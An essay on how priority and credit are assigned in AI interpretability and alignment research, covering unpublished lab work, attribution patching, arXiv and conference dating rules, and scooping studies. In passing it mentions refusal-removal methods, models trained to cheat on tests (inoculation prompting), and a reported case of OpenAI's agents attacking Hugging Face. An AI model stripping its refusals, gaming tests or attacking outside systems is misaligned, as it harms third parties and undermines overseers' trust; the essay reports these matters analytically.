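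The affiliations are mixed here too. Two of the four researchers on the "outside" June paper, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's paper came partly from a fellowship programme for researchers who weren't regular employees. Its co-authors included Arditi, who had led the refusal work that Dan H and Zou complained about in 2024, and Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment.

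## Unpublished work inside the labs

Turner could point to a public post for his forecast about steering vectors. People at frontier labs often can't do that, because much of their work stays inside the company for months and some is never published. The order of publication can therefore make it look as if a lab had an idea later than it did. Secrecy also lets a lab claim it had an idea first when nobody outside can check.

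### Why the work stays private

Competition is the most obvious reason labs leave work unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) also describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and says researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which introduced the design behind today's language models.

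Google DeepMind reportedly held back some results because of what they showed, including work in which Google's own models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's (Sherwood News, *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, the company responds that its rules tell researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. That doesn't contradict the scientists, since the company could still delay the few papers that matter most to its products.

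For alignment research, a lot depends on what counts as strategic. A better way to train on preference pairs might well count, because it improves a chatbot, but an experiment on the activations of a small model probably wouldn't.

Safety review can also delay publication. A method for switching off a model's refusals helps researchers study refusal, but it also helps someone who wants the model to write malware. A lab has reason to review a paper describing such a method even if it contains nothing a competitor would want.

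Work inside the labs often goes unpublished because it isn't worth writing up, rather than because someone blocks the paper. Lab employees depend less on publications than outside researchers do, and a team can use a method every day without writing a paper about it. Anthropic said in its May 2023 notes that some of the points were minor ones it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about".

Outsiders see this work only in pieces. A system card, the document a lab releases with a new model to describe its abilities and risks, may include a paragraph on an internal method. Researchers mention old projects in passing, and former employees sometimes write them up.

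Researchers who leave a lab aren't always free to talk. Some at Google DeepMind in Britain have contracts that bar them for life from criticizing the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. In October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has since dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires, but existing contracts haven't changed. A former employee who wrote "we had this a year earlier and management sat on it" would be criticizing the company as well as claiming priority.

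### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is a method that did come out through a former employee, and both he and the lab have described its origin.

Attribution patching is a fast version of activation patching, which researchers use to find the parts of a model that matter for a particular behaviour. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in a key detail, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is". They then rerun the Poland prompt with one activation replaced by its value from the France run, and measure how far the answer moves from Warsaw towards Paris. Each replacement requires another run of the model, or forward pass, so testing 100,000 activations takes 100,000 forward passes.

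Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $m$ measure the answer, for example as the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Warsaw". If an activation is $a$ in the Polish run and $a'$ in the French one, the estimated effect of replacing it is

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The derivative is the rate at which $m$ changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives this rate for every activation. The method therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are.

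Suppose an activation is 1 in the Polish run and 3 in the French one, and the rate is 0.5. The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1. But this assumes the rate stays at 0.5 throughout. If it drops to zero once the activation passes 2, the true effect is only 0.5. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure in the method. Anthropic's team also warned readers to be careful with layernorm, the step that rescales the model's activations.

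In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes his post as a write-up of an incomplete project from his time at Anthropic. He gives a significant amount of the credit to the team he worked with there (Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume) and says he later cleaned it up in his personal time. Anthropic agrees in the May 2023 notes, where it says Nanda developed the method "in collaboration with several of us a while back" and welcomes the write-up.

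Neither statement gives a date for the private work. The project can't predate Anthropic, which started in 2021, and the post was public by May 2023, so the method stayed private for a little over two years at most. The post's publication date is also uncertain. Anthropic called the post recent in May 2023, but Kramár and colleagues cite it as "Nanda, 2022", and Nanda was one of their paper's four authors.

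Later researchers usually credit Nanda. Kramár and colleagues name only him when they introduce the method, which is normal, because people cite the document they can read. In its April 2024 notes, *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team refers readers to Kramár and colleagues for attribution patching, all four of whom worked at Google DeepMind. Someone who followed only that reference would have little reason to suspect that people at Anthropic had helped develop the method.

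The method also had a published precedent. In May 2023, Anthropic's team pointed out that multiplying gradients by activations had already been useful for studying vision models, and cited *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier article by Olah and others. So the unpublished step was probably using this product in language models as a less compute-intensive substitute for activation patching.

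Once the method was public, others improved on it. Syed, Rager and Conmy used it to find the subnetworks that perform particular tasks, and reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that it beat all existing automated methods. This is a good reason to give Nanda much of the credit, whatever his share of the original idea, because they could not have used a method that only Anthropic knew about.

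### Notes from a lab meeting

Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat its informal notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The request is reasonable because the team changes its mind.

In May 2023 Anthropic described small models it had trained to complete patterns in which an earlier word and the current word together determine the next one. The models spread each pattern over at least two attention heads, and Anthropic called this attention head superposition. By July it had worked out how a simpler model with two heads does the task. One head predicts the next word as if the earlier word were there, and the other cancels that prediction if it isn't. Anthropic then said it was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description of its example.

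If an outside group had published a full paper on attention head superposition that June, Anthropic would still have been first by date. But Anthropic had asked readers not to give its claim much weight, and it partly withdrew the claim two months after making it. A lab can't fairly claim full credit for its correct notes if it also asks readers to excuse its mistaken ones.

Still, an informal note on a public website is public. It should count as publishing an idea if it is specific enough for a stranger to try. A proposal in the April 2024 notes meets this standard. Ordinary sparse autoencoders learn to describe activations with few features. The team suggested that few of those features should affect the model's output, too, and proposed adding two terms to the loss:

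$$\alpha\,\lVert f \odot \nabla_f \ell \rVert_1 \;+\; \beta\,\left|(x-\hat{x})\cdot\nabla_x \ell\right|$$

$\ell$ is the language model's loss, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The first term multiplies activations by gradients, as attribution patching does, and penalizes the autoencoder when many features matter to the output at once. The second term penalizes it for leaving out parts of the activations that affect the output.

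The team tried this briefly on a one-layer model and found the features about as good as its usual ones. It said it might not return to the idea for a few months and that someone else might like to investigate it in the meantime. Anyone who did should credit Anthropic with the idea, but if they got it to work on a large model, they would deserve the credit for showing that it works, since Anthropic's brief test had found no clear improvement.

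### What a publication delay does

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much slower publication could distort the record. A lab and an outside group have the same idea. The lab's idea comes anywhere from 6 months before the outsiders' to 6 months after, with all gaps equally likely, so each side is first half the time. Both need the same time to do the work, but the lab takes 3 months longer to publish.

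Let $D$ be the number of months by which the lab's idea came later, with a negative number if it came earlier. The lab publishes first only if $D + 3 < 0$, which means it needs a lead of more than 3 months. That covers 3 months of a 12-month range:

$$P(\text{lab publishes first}) = \frac{6-3}{12} = 25\%$$

The outsiders publish first in the other 75% of cases, and in a third of those the lab had the idea first. Other delays give these results:

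| Extra delay at the lab | Lab publishes first | Lab had the idea first, among cases where outsiders publish first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| 1 month | 42% | 14% |
| 3 months | 25% | 33% |
| 6 months | 0% | 50% |

The Financial Times reported a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind. With a delay that long, the lab in this model never publishes first, although it still comes up with half the ideas first.

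With the three-month delay, the order of publication is misleading only when the lab's paper comes out within 3 months after the outsiders'. In that case, the lab had the idea first despite publishing second. Otherwise, whoever published first also had the idea first. Real delays vary, and outsiders don't know how long they are, so nobody can apply this rule to an actual dispute. Still, it suggests that claims about who was first need the most care when the two publication dates are close.

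The delay matters less when the two groups have the idea further apart in time. If the gap could be up to two years in either direction, an extra 3 months would lower the lab's chance of publishing first only from 50% to about 44%. The lab could also be the faster side, since it may have more staff and computing power and can publish on its own website, while an independent researcher with another job might take a year to finish. If the gap were at most six months and the outsiders took the extra 3 months, they would publish first only 25% of the time.

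The model also assumes that both sides eventually publish. If the lab drops its project after the outsiders' paper appears, as Merton thought runners-up often do, the public record shows only one discoverer.

### "We had this internally"

Because labs don't publish all their work, it's quite plausible that they sometimes have ideas before the people who publish them. That doesn't make any particular claim that a lab was first believable, since such claims are biased in the lab's favor.

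A lab has little reason to say "we had this internally" until a rival publishes, and by then everyone knows the idea was good. Suppose a team has 100 untested ideas in its notes, and outsiders later show that five of them work. The team can truthfully say it had all five. Nobody hears about the other 95, so the team seems to have known which ideas would work, even though it hadn't singled out those five in its notes.

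The claim "we had this" is also vague, because it could mean a working system or one sentence in a company chat. After reading someone else's paper, people can easily remember that sentence as clearer than it was.

Labs have even less reason to announce that they had an idea and it failed. Anthropic made a partial exception in April 2024, when it said that its researchers had spent significant effort over the years trying to remove layernorm. It gave no details there, so outsiders couldn't learn what to avoid. If someone else now found a good way to remove layernorm, the statement would be evidence that Anthropic had wanted one, but not that it had found one.

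Dated code would make a claim of prior work much more credible, especially with logs showing that the code ran and what it produced. The records should also show what the early version lacked, since the missing part may be the outsiders' contribution. But a company controls its own files and can easily change their dates, so a date that someone outside the company can confirm is better.

A lab can establish when it had an idea without revealing the idea at the time. It can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file so that finding another file with the same code is practically impossible. Releasing the file later proves that it existed when the hash appeared. But a lab could publish hashes for 100 ideas and release the files for only the five that worked. To be convincing, it would have to say how many hashes it had published and release the files for the failures as well.

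Witnesses outside the firm can help if they are free to speak. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Reuters saw a contract that can stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it routinely redacts confidential information.

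Labs may have good reasons for their confidentiality rules, but an unpublished method is an obvious example of a trade secret, so an evaluator who saw the method working in March might need the lab's permission to say so. The lab would have more reason to give permission when the testimony helped its case.

Even invited investigators can struggle to get complete records. When the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A dispute over who first thought of a loss function is unlikely to get that much investigation.

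The claim that Anthropic's team helped develop attribution patching is believable by these standards, even without public code from the time. Nanda had nothing obvious to gain by sharing credit with former colleagues, the lab's account matches his, and neither was trying to take credit from a rival who had published first.

### How outside knowledge reaches the labs

Labs also learn about outsiders' work before it is public. Their employees read drafts, review conference papers, and hear from visitors about work in progress. None of this requires bad faith. A referee can't help remembering a good idea, but may later forget where it came from.

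Hiring probably brings in more. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Its own team had 17 people and had hired ten in 2023. New employees bring unfinished projects and knowledge of what didn't work elsewhere. Hoagy Cunningham, who had moved to Anthropic from the outside sparse-autoencoder group, co-wrote the "Research By Other Groups" section of the same notes.

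Outsiders also type unpublished work into the labs' products. A recent dispute in biology shows how hard it is to find out whether this matters. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reported that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 AI agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for a known type of enzyme.

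Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper about the system with Claude. This time an outsider was claiming earlier unpublished work after a lab had published, and the claim should have to meet the same standards as a lab's.

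The New York Times reviewed Slack messages, figures and other records from Mestre that seemed to show Claude was extensively involved in his research, according to its article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been talking with Mestre about these systems for years. A 2023 patent filing also covers the enzymes Mestre found and names him as a co-inventor.

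The filing may not cover the disputed part, though. Anthropic says Claude's key contribution was identifying the repeats and an associated protein. Mestre says his group found those more than a year ago, which could easily mean after 2023.

Good evidence that Mestre had the finding first does not show that Anthropic got it from him. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, though outsiders can't check either claim. Mestre says he can't show that the company took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that either his information somehow reached the model through training, or Anthropic's scientists brought more knowledge and direction to the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible.

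Coincidence is also possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Anthropic's report did not give the exact prompts. Publishing them with the agents' logs would help show how much direction the scientists gave, but it wouldn't rule out Mestre's other explanation, that Claude may have learned something from his drafts during training. The logs of a later search might not show that, and checking it would require access to the training data.

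Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects many scientists to think twice before entering unpublished results into AI tools. Alignment researchers have an extra reason to hesitate, because the company whose model they use for code and drafts may be working on the same problem.

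## Publication dates and the rules on concurrent work

Outsiders can rarely date unpublished work, so people usually decide who was first by comparing publication dates. But one paper can have several dates. For example, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024, but the paper's arXiv number is from May 2026.

### What each date records

| Date | Who sets it | What can change afterwards |
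|---|---|---|
| Forum post | The forum's software | The author can edit the text under the old date |
| First arXiv version | arXiv | Nothing |
| Later arXiv version | arXiv | Nothing, and readers can still open the earlier versions |
| Company web page | The company | The text and the date |
| ICLR submission | The conference's submission system | Authors can revise it once the reviews are out |
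| Acceptance | The conference | Authors still prepare a final version |

arXiv's dates are the hardest to dispute, because authors can't backdate a paper or quietly replace an old version. But people tend to read the newest version and cite the oldest date. If the authors of a 2023 preprint added a result in 2024, a reader has to open the first version to find that out.

Forum posts are easier to alter. The refusal team openly edited its post in 2024, adding a related-work section after Dan H and Zou complained. The comments under a post can help show what it said earlier, because readers often quote the text. For a company's web page, the best check is a copy that an outside archive saved at the time.

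A conference submission can establish a date nearly as well as a preprint. ICLR, one of the three main machine learning conferences along with NeurIPS and ICML, doesn't let authors edit a paper between the deadline and the release of the reviews. If they revise it after that, the organizers use software to compare the new version with the original. After the decisions, ICLR publishes every submission with its authors' names, including the rejected ones. NeurIPS (2026) publishes a rejected paper only if its authors opt in within two weeks, so many rejected papers probably leave no public record.

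Acceptance dates are the least useful for deciding priority, since they depend on the reviewers as much as on the researchers. ICML began assigning papers to reviewers on 29 January 2026 and told authors the results on 30 April. If two groups finish on the same day but reviewers reject one group's paper a few times, that paper could easily be accepted a year after the other.

### *Scaling Monosemanticity* on arXiv

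Templeton and colleagues published their paper on Anthropic's site on 21 May 2024. The arXiv copy has the same date on its title page, but its number begins with 2605, the code for May 2026.

A database that sorts papers by arXiv date would put *Scaling Monosemanticity* almost two years after OpenAI's June 2024 paper on scaling sparse autoencoders, even though Anthropic published a few weeks before OpenAI. A student who relied on the database could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had followed OpenAI.

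The arXiv copy makes this mistake easier because it still opens by saying that Anthropic demonstrated the results in *Towards Monosemanticity* "eight months ago". A reader who counts back from May 2026 would date those results to September 2025, nearly two years too late. The copy also has an abstract that the web page lacks, so the abstract may be newer than the date printed above it.

Other evidence supports the 2024 date. Templeton and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3 Sonnet released on 4 March 2024, and they describe it as the exact model in production when they wrote. Golden Gate Claude and the reactions to it also date from May 2024. In this case, Anthropic's own date is the right one for deciding priority. The arXiv date is also accurate, but it shows only when someone uploaded the paper.

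### What the conferences count as concurrent

Conferences need a rule for rival papers that come out while a group is finishing its own. Otherwise a referee could reject a paper because of a preprint that appeared the week before.

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treats papers that went online after 1 March as "contemporaneous" with the submissions. Its deadlines usually fall in May, so the window is probably a little over two months. Referees can't reject a submission because of a contemporaneous paper, but authors should still cite and discuss such papers, and compare results where feasible. arXiv preprints count the same as published papers. If the date is unclear, the area chair, who oversees the referees, decides.

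ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* exempts authors from discussing work that became public in the two months before the full-paper deadline. Older preprints count as prior work. The exemption doesn't cover papers that share an author with the submission. If both of Neel Nanda's 2024 papers on sparse autoencoders had come out in the same month, a group submitting one of them to ICML would have had to treat the other as prior work.

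ICLR 2026 also used a two-month window, but counted it from publication at a peer-reviewed venue. Authors did not have to compare their work with a paper that was only on arXiv, however old, because ICLR excused them for not knowing about work that hadn't been peer reviewed. It strongly encouraged them to cite any such papers they knew about. Read literally, this rule lets someone submit a paper on sparse autoencoders without comparing it with either of Anthropic's best-known papers on the subject.

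Even the deadline used to apply the rule can be uncertain. ICLR's author guidelines give 16 September 2026 as the deadline for the 2027 conference, but its home page gives 25 September. If the two-month rule stays the same, a paper published on 20 July would count as concurrent work under the first deadline and prior work under the second.

### The 2023 papers under today's rules

Suppose Anthropic had submitted *Towards Monosemanticity* to a conference under today's rules, with a deadline of 4 October 2023, the day the paper came out. Three pieces of outside work were already public by then.

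| Outside work | Public for | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture's report, December 2022 | More than nine months | Prior work | Prior work | No comparison required |
| Forum post of 17 July 2023 | Eleven weeks | Borderline | Prior work | No comparison required |
| Preprint, September 2023 | About three weeks | Concurrent, but authors should cite it | Concurrent, and citing it is optional | No comparison required |

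Whether the outside group's main result was prior or concurrent work depends on the conference and on which document sets the date. Under ICML's rule, it was prior work if the July post counts and concurrent if only the preprint does. ICML's wording covers any work that authors have made public, which would seem to include a forum post. NeurIPS's wording refers to papers, so an area chair would have to decide whether a forum post is one.

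The dates also don't matter if one group influenced the other. NeurIPS treats any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whenever it appeared, and ICML requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced them. Anthropic did cite the preprint, but the three-week gap might not have excused it from doing so, because members of the two 2023 groups had commented on each other's drafts.

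The conferences wrote these rules to protect authors from unfair rejection, so the rules are a poor guide to who was first. Referees can treat a group's work as concurrent even if it came second.

### Posting early to stake a claim

A researcher who wants a secure date can post a preprint as soon as the work is presentable, or even before it is. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) uses the term "flag-planting" for posting to claim a result before someone else does. It quotes Yoav Goldberg, who complained that researchers, especially in strong groups, were posting preliminary and often incomplete work for this purpose. Dan H wanted arXiv dates to decide priority so that people wouldn't rush to post fragments on forums, but Goldberg's complaint suggests they would post them on arXiv instead.

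In *ArXiving Before Submission Helps Everyone*, Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) argue for posting papers early, and that doing so helps early-career researchers most, because a famous laboratory can survive a rejection much more easily than a student with no publications. Conferences also reject many good papers, so a researcher who waits for acceptance may wait for years, and another group may publish the idea first.

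One simulation follows a paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each attempt. After every rejection, another researcher may have the same idea and start submitting a paper on it. The original author is scooped if the rival's paper is accepted first.

The risk can be worked out by hand for a single rival with the same 20% chance. Once the rival has appeared, the author gets in 20% of the time in each round, and only the rival gets in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. The author therefore ends up scooped in 16/36 of these cases, or 4/9. If $p$ is the chance that a rival appears after a rejection, the author's overall risk $S$ satisfies

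$$S = 0.8\left[\tfrac{4}{9}\,p + (1-p)\,S\right]$$

With $p$ at 10%, the risk is about 13%, and at 50% it is about 30%. The model overestimates the risk for very good papers, which have a better than 20% chance of acceptance each time, and underestimates it in a crowded field, where rivals may already be at work before the author first submits.

A scooped researcher who waited to publish can prove they had the idea earlier if they have a rejected ICLR submission, because those are public. Mishkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that such a researcher has no way to prove it, though an author who submits only to conferences that keep rejected papers private would have little evidence.

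### SiLU and Swish

Their best example concerns an activation function, the small formula that a neural network applies to the numbers passing through a layer. The SiLU is a smoother alternative to the ReLU that many sparse autoencoders use:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

It turns 2 into about 1.76 and −1 into about −0.27.

According to Mishkin and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a function called the SiLU in an arXiv preprint in June 2016, and ICLR rejected their paper for its 2017 conference. Later in 2017, a team at Google Brain proposed the same function and called it Swish. ICLR accepted the Google paper for a workshop, and Swish became popular while the SiLU went unnoticed. But the preprint showed who had published first, and the widely used programming libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch adopted the name SiLU.

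The two functions are identical, but it is less clear who deserves the credit. Hendrycks and Gimpel named their preprint, *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, after a different function and mentioned the SiLU only in passing. By Patinkin's standard, which excludes passing remarks, the Google team would have the better claim to the discovery. The libraries went by the earlier date instead, but the name Swish survives in SwiGLU, a component of many current language models.

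ICML and ICLR would disagree about this case too under their current rules. The preprint was sixteen months old when the Google paper reached arXiv. ICML would count it as prior work, but ICLR's 2026 rule wouldn't have required the Google team to compare Swish with it. Hendrycks had already seen an arXiv date used to restore a function's earlier name when he argued, as Dan H, that such dates should decide priority.

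### Do early preprints get more citations?

Feldman and colleagues compared 4,392 papers from leading computer science conferences held between 2007 and 2016. Every paper had passed peer review and was on arXiv. Some authors had posted before acceptance and others after. The researchers couldn't get exact acceptance dates for all the conferences, so they counted a paper as early if it reached arXiv no later than 28 days after the submission deadline. They counted each paper's citations in the calendar year after the conference.

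Their statistical model multiplies a paper's expected citations by a factor for each of its characteristics:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{citations}] = \exp\left(w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots\right)$$

For early posting, $x$ is 1 if the paper was early and 0 if it wasn't. The model also allows for the conference, for how long the paper had been on arXiv before the counting year, and for the most prominent author's h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

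Early papers had about 65% more citations than otherwise similar late ones (estimated weight 0.503, $e^{0.503} \approx 1.65$), with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 94%. The difference rose to 75% for "influential" citations, a stricter count that leaves out self-citations. The difference associated with fame was even larger. Papers whose most prominent author had an h-index of 42 or more got nearly three times as many citations as those in the lowest h-index group.

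This doesn't show that posting early leads to more citations, because authors choose when to post. They are probably quickest when they think a result is important or know that rivals are close, and important results on popular topics attract citations anyway. The h-index only roughly controls for this. Feldman and colleagues also cite a 2007 study of physics papers by Henk Moed, who found that much of the citation advantage of arXiv papers reflected their quality. The estimated effect of time on arXiv was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there is little evidence that early papers gained simply from having more time to be read.

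Feldman and colleagues warn that their result isn't causal, and they invite conferences to run an experiment that randomly assigns which authors post before review. Mishkin and colleagues repeat the 65% figure as an argument for early posting but leave out the warning.

The study is even weaker evidence about disputes over credit. Feldman and colleagues introduce it with two researchers who independently develop the same method, one of whom posts early and gets most of the credit. This is plausible, but their data contain no such matched pairs, and an early paper could gain citations without taking any from a rival. They also included only papers that a conference accepted, so they can't show how early posting affects researchers whose papers are rejected, the group Mishkin and colleagues think needs it most.

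The two groups disagree about what to do. Feldman and colleagues suggest preprints that stay anonymous for a limited time, as on the platform ICLR used for its 2018 conference. Such a preprint would still establish a date, and its authors could claim it later. Mishkin and colleagues reply that anonymity makes it harder to share code and stops young researchers from becoming known.

They accept that posting under one's own name may be a slight disadvantage. They cite a study of ICLR papers in which early posting was associated with a rise of up to 5 percentage points in the chance of acceptance for most authors, and a fall of 3 points for completely unknown ones. They call such effects marginal, but ICLR accepted only 20–25% of papers, so a fall of 3 points would reduce an unknown author's chances by more than a tenth. A secure date might still be worth that, particularly if rivals are close.

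### Releasing papers together

Two groups that learn of each other before publishing can avoid a race by releasing their papers together. Two groups did this in October 2025 with papers on inoculation prompting, a way to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw. If all the programs in a training set cheat on their tests, for example, ordinary training would teach the model to cheat. With inoculation prompting, researchers add a request for cheating to the training prompts and leave it out when they use the model, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat when nobody asks.

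Two papers share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Daniel Tan led one, mostly with colleagues outside the frontier labs, and Nevan Wichers led the other, with coauthors including Samuel Marks and Fabien Roger of Anthropic. Researchers from both groups announced the papers in a single forum post. Readers of the post learn about both papers, which makes it much less likely that one group will get all the credit by accident.

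The shared name suggests that the groups were in contact before publication, so it isn't evidence that they thought of the idea independently. They also announced their work together, so the publication dates don't show which project started first, and either could have started months before the other. Both groups could draw on a control experiment from the February 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, in which the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Inoculation prompting is a fairly small step from that result, so it is plausible that more than one group took it.

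Joint release has drawbacks. The group that finishes first has to wait, and a third group may publish in the meantime. A lab may also be unable to promise a date if its managers have to approve the paper. The groups also have to know about each other, which is less likely for an independent researcher with few contacts inside the labs. Groups that do release together could state in each paper when the work began and when they learned of the other project, since readers will no longer be able to guess this from the publication dates.

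## Natural experiments: what happens when two groups make the same discovery

The study of early preprints couldn't show whether posting first takes credit from a rival, because its data contained no pairs of rivals. A better test would follow two papers that report the same finding at about the same time. If one gets far more citations, the reason must be something other than the finding, such as who wrote the papers, where they appeared or which came out first. This is a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody could arrange on purpose but that events have already set up.

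The comparison works only if the two findings are the same, since otherwise people may just be citing the better one, and if people can find and cite either paper. To measure the effect of coming first, the order also has to be close to random. If famous teams usually publish first, comparing first papers with second ones partly compares famous teams with obscure ones. Finally, whoever collects the pairs mustn't select them by the credit they received, because a search for pairs of well-known papers will miss every case in which one group got all the credit.

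### Universities and companies

Bikard (2018), in *Made in academia*, asked whether inventors pay less attention to a discovery when it comes from a university than when it comes from a company. He found his pairs through a habit of scientists, who tend to cite two papers side by side when they think the teams share the credit. He took 42,106 articles that 15 leading journals had published between 2000 and 2010, and looked at pairs of papers in their reference lists. The two papers had to have different authors and come out no more than a calendar year apart. For each pair he calculated

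$$J = \frac{\text{articles citing both papers}}{\text{articles citing at least one}}$$

and kept the pair if $J$ was above 50%. If 60 articles cite both papers and another 40 cite only one, for example, $J$ is 60%. A program then checked whether the articles citing both always cited them side by side. This left 720 pairs, of which 49 matched a university paper with a company one. Some papers belonged to more than one pair, so the final sample was 39 discoveries reported in 90 papers.

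The papers on each discovery were very similar. They came out 2.2 months apart on average, and for 24 of the 39 discoveries they ran back to back in a journal. Bikard hired ten postdoctoral researchers to compare the papers with the authors' names removed. The only clear difference between the two groups was that the university papers tended to be more detailed.

He then looked at 479 American patents that cited at least one of the papers. One patent, from a San Diego company, covers treatments for obesity and other diseases. It cites a paper from Millennium Pharmaceuticals on a mutation that makes mice obese, but not Rockefeller University's paper on the same mutation. This turned out to be typical. When inventors cited only one paper, they were twice as likely to choose the company's. In about 43% of the observations they had cited all the papers on the discovery, which gives roughly

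$$\text{company: } 0.43 + 0.57 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.81, \qquad \text{university: } 0.43 + 0.57 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.62$$

The university paper's chance of a citation is 23% lower, which is Bikard's headline result.

Bikard's explanation comes from 50 interviews, mostly with scientists and inventors. Many inventors doubted that academic results would hold up in their own laboratories. A scientist at a biotechnology firm said academics are trying to get into a prestigious journal, while a company needs a drug that works, and any error along the way will eventually cause it to fail. Personal connections don't seem to explain the gap, because it remained when Bikard left out inventors who had ever written a paper with one of the authors. Papers from the most prestigious universities were at a disadvantage too.

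Bikard doesn't claim that the inventors are wrong to be wary, since company papers may be more reliable. His sample is also small and comes mostly from the life sciences. A more important limit for disputes over credit is that he selects discoveries for which scientists had already cited both papers heavily. This is reasonable in a study of patents, but it means he can't measure how scientists themselves divide the credit. He suspects they may favour universities.

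Bikard and various co-authors have used the same design to study other traits. *Standing on the Shoulders of (Male) Giants* reports that papers by women received 37% fewer patent citations than papers by men on the same idea. Bikard and Marx (2019), in *Bridging Academia and Industry*, used 147 simultaneous discoveries to help confirm that companies pay extra attention to academic work from geographic hubs. A frontier lab and an outside group can easily differ in location and team composition as well as affiliation, so even a perfectly matched pair of papers wouldn't show which difference mattered.

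### Races in the Protein Data Bank

To measure how much scientists lose by coming second, researchers need to find those who did, even when nobody cites them. Hill and Stein (2025) found them in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, for *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database records the upload date but keeps the structure secret until the paper comes out, usually for two to six months. If no paper appears, it releases the structure after a year.

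Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if both had uploaded structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. The team whose structure became public first won. The other team had already finished its work, so it couldn't have copied the winner's structure, and it would probably have been first without the winner. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

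Two teams raced to determine the structure of a protein complex that helps with metabolism and clearing toxins. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden, and its structure became public two months before Leiden's. The two structures were nearly identical. After five years, Irvine's paper in *Science* had 52 citations and Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* had 39. Someone who saw only the papers would not have known that Leiden had the data first.

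The order of finishing wasn't perfectly random. Winners were more likely to come from a top-50 university (28%, compared with 22% of losers). Hill and Stein used each team's record to predict how many citations its paper would normally get, and the predictions for winners were only about 6% higher. Adjusting for differences like these hardly changed the results.

### What losing costs

Losing teams were 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all, compared with a publication rate of 88% for winners. They were about 20% less likely to get into one of the ten leading journals, and they received 21% fewer citations over five years. If the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the loser's therefore gets 79, and the loser's share of the total is

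$$\frac{79}{100 + 79} \approx 44\%$$

This is much more even than the winner-take-all contest that economists have often assumed.

Most of the penalty for losing a race seems to come from journal editors and referees, and the people who later read and cite the papers seem to add little to it. Among races in which both teams published in ranked journals, the citation gap was 16%, and it shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Top journals printed some papers by losing teams, but 90% of those papers were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

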